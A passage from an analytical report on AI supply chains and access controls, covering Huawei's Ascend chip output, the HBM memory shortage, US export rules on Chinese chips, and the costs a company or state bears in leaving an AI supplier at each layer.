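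Huawei raised the 950DT's price to over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) in September, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, which would give the chip as much bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 B300. At the September price, it gives just over half as much. But the Shanghai company can't legally buy a B300. On the grey market, an H200 costs about 750,000 yuan as part of a server. The 950DT costs about a third as much and has half the H200's arithmetic speed and 83% of its bandwidth.

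### Output and yield

SMIC doesn't publish its yield, the share of dies that work. A common approximation is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%. With the same density of defects, an 800-square-millimetre die would yield only 12%. By this formula, the 910C's dies of about 665 square millimetres would yield 18%, and the 950's dies of about 400 would yield 35%. The 70% is an assumption, but the calculation shows why Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950.

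Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites an estimate by the bank JP Morgan that turning an SMIC wafer into finished Ascend chips takes about eight months, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips agrees with Huawei's target, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. An earlier plan was for up to 1.6 million dies, enough for only 800,000 chips with two dies each, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

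About 230,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate depend on smuggled memory, a part Epoch AI calls highly speculative. It inferred the amount of memory from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. If the distributors charged more, they sold less memory than Epoch AI inferred. Another 240,000 chips depend on Chinese HBM. This part is also doubtful, because Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume.

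### Is the shortage memory or lithography?

Memory currently limits how many Ascends Huawei can make. If a wafer holds about 140 of the 950's dies and 35% of them work, the 2.1 million dies for this year's 950s would take about 3,600 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Even with a yield of 12%, Huawei would need only about a sixth of that. Other chips compete for the same wafers, including Huawei's phone processors and the accelerators of its Chinese rival Cambricon, but SMIC seems to have plenty of capacity.

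HBM is much scarcer. CXMT, China's largest maker of computer memory, planned to start limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation, in late 2026. Only 20% to 30% of its chips were usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. One source said CXMT's product performed more like the previous generation.

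Huawei has told some customers to find their own memory, according to a report by The Information summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). US rules forbid selling HBM to China on its own, but whether a package containing both a processor and memory can be sold there depends on the processor's performance. Smugglers therefore have HBM attached to processors too weak for any data centre and ship the packages to Hong Kong. Couriers carry them into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. A broker in Shenzhen said that one unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a 96-gigabyte 950DT would cost about $16,000, over two fifths of the card's September price. The report describes how the smuggling works, but it relies heavily on anonymous dealers and doesn't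 say how much memory is smuggled.

Lithography limits how fast each chip can be, and it will matter more as China makes more memory. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's output with what Huawei could produce using only Chinese HBM:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Combined lead | About 200 times | About 100 times |

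The two shortages are also connected, because CXMT has to make its memory without EUV machines.

Huawei is designing its own HBM with twice as many data connections as the latest industry standard. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, warns that the precise bonding this requires could reduce yields. Huawei has published plans to put 288 gigabytes of this memory in its next chip, the Ascend 960. But according to The Information, Huawei told customers that the 960DT would mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. If so, Huawei's next flagship will depend on memory that the United States forbids those companies to sell to China.

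### More chips instead of better ones

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips in 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack. The new Atlas 950 SuperPoD can link 8,192. Many small chips suit a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K3, because each can hold just a few of the experts.

Huawei can't give all 8,192 chips in its SuperPoD equally fast connections to one another. The system groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in total, and data moving between pods can be delayed by congestion. Developers therefore have to arrange their programs so that chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well this works.

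Matching one B300 in 4-bit arithmetic takes about seven 950s. If each 950 draws 600 watts (an assumption), the seven use 4,200 watts, three times as much as a B300, before counting the optical links between racks. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $2,000 a year, very little compared with the price of seven 950DTs, about $260,000. The bigger difficulty may be that the data centre needs three times the power supply.

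Failures also become more frequent as a system grows. If each chip and its connections failed once in five years on average, a 72-chip rack would have a failure every 25 days, and an 8,192-chip system would have one every five hours. A failure during training can stop the whole run and erase all progress since the last saved copy.

Huawei says it has deployed over 1,000 systems of linked chips, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026) says these are Atlas 950s, but 1,000 full-sized Atlas 950s would contain 8.2 million chips, over five times Huawei's estimated output for 2026. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) says the systems use the older 910C chip, which is more plausible because 1,000 systems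 with 384 chips each would need only 384,000 chips.

### Moving a model to Ascend

Developers have spent years writing and tuning programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software. CANN, Huawei's equivalent, is younger and harder to use. A developer switching to Ascend must adapt the low-level routines that do the arithmetic and move data between chips, then check that the results are still correct.

This is easier when serving a model than when training one. A provider can run many separate copies of a finished model, so an error affects few users. Training needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Large models can be trained on Ascend, however. Huawei, which knows the chips better than most developers do, reported in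 2025 that it had trained its own 718-billion-weight model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 of them.

The 950 should make the change easier, because Huawei added hardware support for CUDA's programming style. Huawei has also opened much of CANN's code to outside developers. If Chinese labs have to use Ascend, they will find faults that Huawei can fix, which is how Nvidia's software improved too.

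Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu says Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is weak evidence that developers prefer Ascend, since the US and Chinese governments were both restricting Nvidia's sales. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 910C had sold out by August but that Chinese chips still couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200. Chinese companies also depended on Nvidia chips abroad. The Institute for Progress estimated in October that rented chips in foreign data centres supplied about 24% of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

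### Why using an Ascend may break US law

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and warned companies everywhere against using advanced Chinese chips. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. General Prohibition 10, a rule in the EAR, bars buying, using, financing or servicing an item if you know that someone has broken the regulations in connection with it.

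BIS reasoned that Huawei and other Chinese designers probably used American design software, or that their foundries used equipment based on American technology. The chips would then fall under the EAR even if they had never left China, and the designer would probably have needed a US licence to send its plans to the foundry, as would the foundry to send back the chips. BIS presumes that they had no licences, so anyone who uses the chips risks fines, imprisonment or the loss of access to American exports.

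The guidance lists chips only as examples and covers any Chinese chip above the performance limits in the US rules. It doesn't name the Ascend 950 but still covers it, because the chip performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 8,000, well above the limit of 4,800.

Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* concludes that the guidance amounts to a ban for both Americans and foreigners. A buyer is supposed to ask its supplier whether BIS authorised the chip's production and, if not, to request a waiver. The only exemption is for people who obtain a chip solely to test what it can do. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) describes the guidance as notice to companies in the US and abroad. The prohibition depends on what a company knows, so a company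 that has been warned can hardly claim it didn't know.

The guidance hasn't kept Chinese companies from buying every 910C that Huawei can make. The threat is bigger for buyers elsewhere who also need American technology. In September 2026, Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's chips for a $494 million state AI project, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Even if the whole budget went on 950DTs, it would buy only about 13,000, or roughly 6,700 H100-equivalents. Buying from Huawei would carry a legal risk for Malaysia, but since November it has also needed US licences for most purchases of advanced Nvidia chips. Huawei may have few chips to sell abroad anyway. It admitted in September that it couldn't keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

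### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Its main evidence is that the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024. The gap is longer by some measures, since the Ascend 950 has half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022.

Epoch AI also says that Nvidia's lead in speed per chip will grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. Its range for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra against the Ascend 960 is 9 to 18 times, so 17.5 is near the top, but Epoch uses a figure near the bottom in its own production model.

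Huawei is more optimistic. It has brought the 960DT forward by three quarters to early 2027 and promises a new generation every year. It also plans to use die stacking, which it calls LogicFolding, to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 without EUV machines. Huawei says its first phone chip with stacked layers had 54% more transistors per square millimetre than the previous one. But an accelerator is much larger than a phone chip and produces far more heat. Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend until 2030, and Nvidia is expected to stack denser dies in 2028.

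Huawei can link enough chips for a single system to match the computing capacity of an advanced Nvidia one, and City News Service repeats the claim that its systems do. But China's total supply does not match Nvidia's. Even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2030 to reach only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's in 2028.

China doesn't need to match the US in chips to train a large model. A tenth of Huawei's output for 2026 has the computing power of about 88,000 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the old US rule on unpublished model weights, in about a month. If poorer software limited them to 20%, it would take about two months. A chip shortfall matters more for serving hundreds of millions of users and running many experiments at once.

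### Why few other countries could try

China started with much of the industry it needed. Its chip-packaging companies have filled foreign orders for decades, and CXMT had revenue of $40 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from ordinary memory. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones, so it can practise new manufacturing methods on small chips before using them on large ones. US controls also guarantee customers for Huawei, because Chinese AI companies will buy a slower chip when they can't get a faster one.

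Most countries have neither an advanced foundry nor a maker of HBM, and a new chip factory alone costs tens of billions of dollars. Even the leading countries depend on one another. South Korea makes both memory and advanced chips, but with Dutch lithography machines and American design software. Taiwan has TSMC but buys its HBM mostly from South Korea. The United States designs the best accelerators and has most of them made in Taiwan. A country on good terms with these suppliers can order chips of its own design from TSMC, which is far easier than building the whole supply chain. But either TSMC or the US government can still refuse.

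## What it costs to leave at each layer

The nine cases and current prices only partly support the idea that leaving a supplier takes more time and money at each layer, from the account down to the chip factory. Two examples suggest this pattern. A programmer who loses access to OpenAI's models can open an account with Anthropic in an afternoon, while Huawei has spent years replacing the foreign chipmakers it can no longer use, and its chips are still slower than Nvidia's.

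### The nine cases compared

| Case | Who decides | How fast the gate closes | Whom it hits by mistake | What the gatekeeper sees | How it leaks | Can access return? | What the refused party did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's account rules | Anthropic | At once | Honest customers who look like distillers | Prompts, payments, traffic | False accounts, resellers | Yes | Opened new accounts |
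| Vetting for Mythos and Astra | Anthropic and OpenAI; US officials for one tier | At once, even for one request | Security researchers, small firms | Identity, purpose, most prompts | Jailbreaks, stolen logins | Yes, on a new application | Used weaker or open models |
| Cursor; Israeli unit | OpenAI; Microsoft | 76 days' notice; 50 days after a press report | Cursor's programmers; nobody known | Requests; bills and Microsoft's own records | Personal keys; another cloud | Cut-off cancelled; possible | Negotiated; reportedly moved its data |
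| Fable 5 order | US Commerce Department | Within seven hours | Everyone, Americans included | Almost nothing about users | Hardly at all | Yes, after 19 days | Changed models; one firm sued |
| Kimi K3's weights | Moonshot, until it published | Never, after publication | Nobody | Nothing on private machines | Free copying | Nobody lost it | – |
| Secret weights rule | BIS | Four months, but never enforced | Second-tier allies | Licence applications | Theft | BIS repealed the rule | Lobbied |
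| Remote access rule | BIS | 90 days for existing operators | Local customers in host countries | Data centres' customer records | Split orders, hidden owners | By licence | Too early to say |
| Chips for China | US and Chinese governments | At the next shipment | Ordinary Chinese firms | The declared buyer | Smuggling | For new sales | Smuggled, rented abroad, bought weaker chips |
| Chip production for Huawei | US and allied governments | At the next order | Foreign buyers of Ascends | Suppliers' sales | Front companies, smuggled memory | Yes | Built a Chinese supply chain |

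A supplier can cut off access fastest when users need it for every request. Anthropic could take Fable offline in an evening because no customer had a copy. Chip controls stop only future deliveries, so Chinese companies kept the H800s and H20s they had already bought, and Huawei continued making accelerators from its stockpile of TSMC dies.

Mistakes mostly harm people whom the gatekeeper can't distinguish from its targets. Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, and BIS can't tell which chips ordered for a Malaysian hospital will end up in Shanghai.

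### Another provider, or open weights on rented chips

Suppose a software company in Lyon sells a program that summarises contracts, and the provider of the hosted model behind it closes the account. Each month the company sends the model 500 million tokens and gets 100 million back. At the price of Fable 5.2, $8 per million tokens in and $40 per million out, its bill was

500 × $8 + 100 × $40 = $8,000 a month.

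Assume that an engineer costs the company $10,000 a month, and compare the exits over three years.

Switching to another API is the cheapest way to leave. If two engineers need six weeks to adapt the prompts and tools and test the new model, the switch costs $30,000. There is no further cost if the new provider charges the same price.

The company could instead run Kimi K3, which in practice needs sixteen H200s to hold its weights. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour for each chip, they would cost

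16 × $3 × 730 hours = $35,040 a month.

By the end of 2026, $3 was about the right rental price for an H100 but too low for an H200. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 and the H200 at $6.88 on 28 November. Other sources give different prices, including the median of the on-demand offers AIMultiple tracks and the list price in *AI Cloud pricing*, from the cloud company Nebius.

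| Price of an H200 | Per hour | Sixteen for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | $3.00 | $35,040 |
| AIMultiple, November median | $4.61 | $53,845 |
| Nebius, list price | $5.40 | $63,072 |
| EconoTimes, 28 November | $6.88 | $80,358 |

List prices can overstate what customers pay. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared the $2.74 customers paid with a median advertised price of $3.53. Nebius gives discounts to customers who commit to several months. It also rents out H200s from $0.79 an hour, but it can take them back, so they don't suit a program whose users expect it to work all day.

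Rents also change quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that Nebius raised its H200 price from $4.50 on 1 October. The increase added $10,500 a month to the cost of renting sixteen. Across the market, H200 rents had more than doubled since January. An article on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), puts the rise at 143%, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts it at 160%, although both rely on the same data. Most rents had fallen in the first quarter before rising in the spring.

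The company may also find no GPUs to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that on-demand capacity had sold out and that the price of one-year H100 contracts had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

At Nebius's list price, and with two engineers to keep the system running, K3 would cost the company about $83,000 a month, ten times its old bill. If setup takes six months of engineers' time, or $60,000, the three-year total is $3.05 million. The API would have cost $288,000 over the same period, so leaving it would cost about $2.8 million more than staying.

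### Owned servers

In July 2026, an H100 cost $25,000 to $35,000, according to Spheron, which sells computing power and so has an interest in making ownership look expensive. Assume that an H200 costs $35,000 and that the servers, network and installation add half as much again. Sixteen then cost

16 × $35,000 × 1.5 = $840,000.

Assume another $5,000 a month for power and space. The machines would draw about 20 kilowatts, so at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, electricity would account for $2,900 of that. With the same engineers and set-up work, the company would pay $1.8 million over three years, $1.5 million more than for the API but much less than for rented chips. Compared with renting from Nebius, the purchase pays for itself after

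$840,000 / ($63,072 − $5,000) ≈ 14 months.

If the company could rent at $3 an hour, buying would take 28 months to break even. Buying is a worse choice for a company that might find a new API provider within a year, since it would then have to sell the servers.

Owning larger systems offers a similar saving over renting. The consultancy IntuitionLabs cites an estimate that a rack of 72 GB300 chips costs $5.7 million to deploy and $240,000 to $410,000 a year to run. That comes to $2.60 to $2.90 per chip for each hour of use, if the chips are busy 80% to 90% of the time. Nebius charges $9.50 an hour to rent a B300, a closely related chip.

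### A model, a chip and a factory of one's own

If nobody published good weights, the company would have to train a model. An H100 performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed and $3 an hour, a training run of C operations costs

C / (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600) × $3.

By this calculation, a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations would take 14 million chip-hours and cost $42 million. That number of operations is close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and to the total for Kimi K3 if Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens. A run of 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, over four times the threshold in the repealed rule on secret weights, would take 323 million chip-hours and cost about $1 billion. To finish in 90 days, the company would need 6,500 H100s for the smaller run and 150,000 for the larger.

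These sums leave out staff, data and failed runs. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that hardware makes up roughly half to two thirds of the cost of developing a leading model, so the smaller project would cost between $63 million and $84 million in total. Careful design can greatly reduce the cost. By the same formula, DeepSeek V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations would cost about $7 million.

The price also falls with time. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A model that takes $42 million of computing today would take about $5 million in two years:

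$42 million × 2^(−24/8) ≈ $5.3 million.

By then, though, the company's competitors would be using something better.

If no chip seller would serve the company, it could design an accelerator and ask TSMC to make it. We assume this would take several hundred million dollars and two to three years, including the software. If TSMC and every other foundry refused, the company would need its own factory, and a leading-edge one costs $20 billion or more. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A newcomer would need longer because TSMC already knew how to make the chips. The newcomer would also still depend on ASML for lithography machines.

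| Exit | Extra cost over three years | Time before it works |
|---|---|---|
| Another API | $30,000 | Weeks |
| Kimi K3 on rented chips | $2.8 million | One to three months |
| Kimi K3 on owned servers | $1.5 million | Several months |
| Own model, 2 × 10²⁵ operations | At least $44 million | A year or more |
| Own model, 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations | At least $1 billion | A year or more |
| Own chip, made by a foundry | Several hundred million dollars | Two to three years |
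| Own chip factory | At least $20 billion | Five years or more |

The times are rough assumptions, except for the comparison with TSMC. The figures for owning a model include running the smaller one on owned servers.

### Does each step cost more?

The cost of leaving rises at most steps, but not all. Owned servers cost more than rented ones up front but less over three years, and training a frontier model costs more than designing a chip. Running Kimi K3 costs the company in Lyon at least fifty times as much as switching to another API, though on owned servers that is still only $1.5 million over three years. Having to train a model instead of downloading one would multiply the cost by about thirty. The company avoids that expense because Moonshot has already paid to train K3 and the company can download it for free.

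A company that every developer refused could still use a model with published weights, and would need only computers to run it. Without such weights, it would have almost no affordable alternative. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, accepts that open weights and rented computing power lower the barriers to entry, but points out that users still depend on advanced chips and large cloud companies.

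A company will seldom need to move down a layer, as most of these exits require, because nearly every layer has rival suppliers. EconoTimes found 34 providers advertising H100s in October. A company that one cloud refuses can rent from another, and one that Nvidia refuses can buy from AMD. If a company can switch suppliers this way, leaving hardly gets harder until chip production, where TSMC and ASML have few or no equals.

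Leaving becomes much harder when every supplier in a layer refuses the same customer at once, which a government can arrange but a single company can't. The Shanghai company can't replace Nvidia's chips with AMD's because the same US rules cover both. The claim that leaving gets harder at each layer therefore applies mainly to users whom a government wants to stop, and much less to customers who have quarrelled with a supplier.

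### Quality and volume

The company in Lyon uses too few tokens to keep sixteen H200s busy. If it used ten times as many, the API would cost $2.9 million over three years, about the same as renting the chips and $1.1 million more than owning them. The two servers could probably handle that load. It would be six billion tokens a month, or about 2,300 a second, and at 10% of their peak speed they could process about 7,600 a second.

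At a hundred times the original volume, the API would cost $28.8 million. The company could instead buy the GB300 rack and run nine copies of K3 on it, one on each group of eight chips. If it also employed four engineers, it would spend about $8.4 million and save about $20 million. The saving would be smaller in practice, because an API provider would offer such a customer a discount and other companies sell access to open models. Even so, a large user may save money by leaving the API.

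The cost of leaving depends as much on the model quality the company needs as on its volume. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights fits on a single Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, which has 96 gigabytes of memory and rents from Nebius for $1.80 an hour, or about $1,300 a month. If that model were good enough for summarising contracts, the company would pay $3,800 a month, including a quarter of an engineer's time. That is less than half its old API bill.

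A company that needs the best available answers can't get them by switching to an open model. K3 scored well below Fable on very hard academic questions, and open models generally trail the leading models by several months. If every leading developer refused the company, it could wait for an open model to catch up or spend about $1 billion on computing to train its own. A research laboratory may therefore have more trouble replacing Fable than a much larger firm that uses it to sort mail.

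### What a middle-sized state can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski think that most states can afford control over inference, but that only the United States and China can sustain training at the frontier. They estimate that running open-weight or licensed models for its own sensitive work would cost a state tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

The company's prices give a similar result. Suppose a country wants 10,000 officials to be able to use K3 at the same time, at 50 tokens a second each, or 500,000 tokens a second in total. Each H200 produces about 475 tokens a second at 10% of its peak speed, so the country needs about 1,050 of them. At $52,500 each, including servers and installation, they cost about $55 million.

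The other forms of control that Woodward and Rogoyski consider attainable are also affordable. They estimate that a model fine-tuned for a national language would cost under $10 million, and a national staff of testers and operators would cost tens of millions a year.

Training is harder to classify. Many states could pay $42 million for computing. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 Nvidia chips roughly as fast as H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, they would take about 107 days to perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations and almost seven years to perform 4.6 × 10²⁶. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, a frontier cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws about 25 to 35 times as much power as Isambard-AI.

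A state also has to spend more each year to keep up with the leading models. The hardware and energy cost of those models' final training runs has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If that continued, a state that matched the leaders with a $1 billion run would need a $12 billion run two years later. Growth may be slowing, as Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge, but at the longer-term rate of 2.4 times a year the second run would still cost almost $6 billion. A middle-sized state can't afford to keep up, even if it can train one good model.

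A state that buys its own computers still depends on foreign suppliers. About 70% of the national AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security involve a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates has spent about $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but it accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to get American chips. A state with its own model can also become dependent again. Singh and Sengupta (2025) warn in *Sovereign AI* that repeated updates and connections to outside services can gradually bring foreign suppliers back in.

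Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries. They also want governments to store the weights of an open reserve model at home, with enough computers to run it, because a government that relies on a foreign host for its reserve model can lose access to that model too. Governments should also practise the changeover. They can only negotiate for access to the best models, alone or in groups, by seeking published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Negotiation won't make access certain, but it costs far less than a frontier cluster.

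### Precise at the top, lasting at the bottom?

A common generalisation is that controls near the user are precise but easy to evade, while controls near the factory are imprecise but lasting. Several cases fit this pattern. Anthropic can send one request to a weaker model and answer the next in full, whereas a chip exporter knows only who the declared buyer is. Chinese labs got past Anthropic's account checks with thousands of false identities, but China still has no equivalent of ASML's best chipmaking machines.

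The Fable order affected more people by mistake than any other control in the nine cases, even though Commerce acted on the layer closest to the user. Commerce asked Anthropic to sort users by nationality, which Anthropic didn't know. At any layer, a control can be only as precise as the information available to the people who carry it out. Microsoft was able to close particular subscriptions of the Israeli ministry without reading any files because its billing records were detailed enough.

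Chip controls can't be relied on to last either. The US government reversed its policy on the H20 within four months, and BIS never enforced the rule on secret weights. The controls also have gaps. In September 2026, a company in southern China wanted to rent H200s for up to 134,000 yuan a month, and a supplier called the budget workable, according to the price reporter SMM. If that budget was for a server of eight chips, as it probably was, it comes to about $20,000 a month, or $3.42 per chip-hour, which is less than the company in Lyon would pay at Nebius.

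One quote can't establish a market price, and this one is surprisingly low. At that rent, an H200 server bought at October's grey-market price of six million yuan would take almost four years to earn back its cost, so the owners probably bought their machines earlier for less. But the quote suggests that a Chinese company with a modest budget can get enough chips to run K3, even if it can't get enough to train a successor.

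Whether something leaks depends largely on how easily someone can copy or carry it. Answers and weights cost almost nothing to copy, and a smuggler can carry accelerators in a suitcase. An ASML machine is the size of a bus and needs the maker's engineers to install and maintain it, so nobody can smuggle one that way.

### Several gates at once

The layered controls that Chatham House recommends work well when an attacker has to pass each one in turn. Someone who steals a login for Mythos still has to get past Anthropic's checks on the device or network, and then past monitoring. If each of three independent checks stopped 70% of attackers, only 0.3³, or 2.7%, would get through.

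Real checks are often not independent. A shell company with a convincing owner can pass an ownership check at the API provider, the cloud company and the chip dealer, because all three rely on the same false documents. Each added check also turns away honest customers. If three checks each wrongly refuse 2% of them, and those errors are independent, nearly 6% fail at least one.

Many of the controls in the nine cases stand on different routes instead. If each route r has gates that cost c₁, c₂ and so on to get past, the user takes the cheapest route, and the strength of the whole system is

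min over all routes r of (c₁ + c₂ + …).

Adding a control to one route has little effect when an easier route is open. The Shanghai company can run K3 on chips in China, so stricter account checks at Anthropic hardly affect its access to a good model. To train a large model, its main options were to buy chips, smuggle them or rent them abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the ban on buying chips pushed demand towards renting, which the remote access rule now restricts.

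The limit on renting seems to have had some effect. In late November, EconoTimes reported that Nvidia had asked its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four South-East Asian countries. It also reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai might delay its GLM-5.5 model from November until 2027, and that Moonshot might need twelve months or more between releases instead of six. These predictions came within two weeks of the rule, so they are weak evidence of its lasting effect, but they fit the expectation that a chip ban works better once renting is also restricted.

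Chatham House adds that layered controls need cooperation between allies, because users will exploit gaps between the rules of countries that act alone. One country's rules can also have gaps. The remote access rule, for example, doesn't cover data centres in the United States.

Cooperation has a drawback for dependent countries. If one government can close accounts, restrict the hosts of open weights and withhold chips, it can cut off all of a dependent state's alternatives at once. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington because it could not rely on an assurance that Washington could withdraw.
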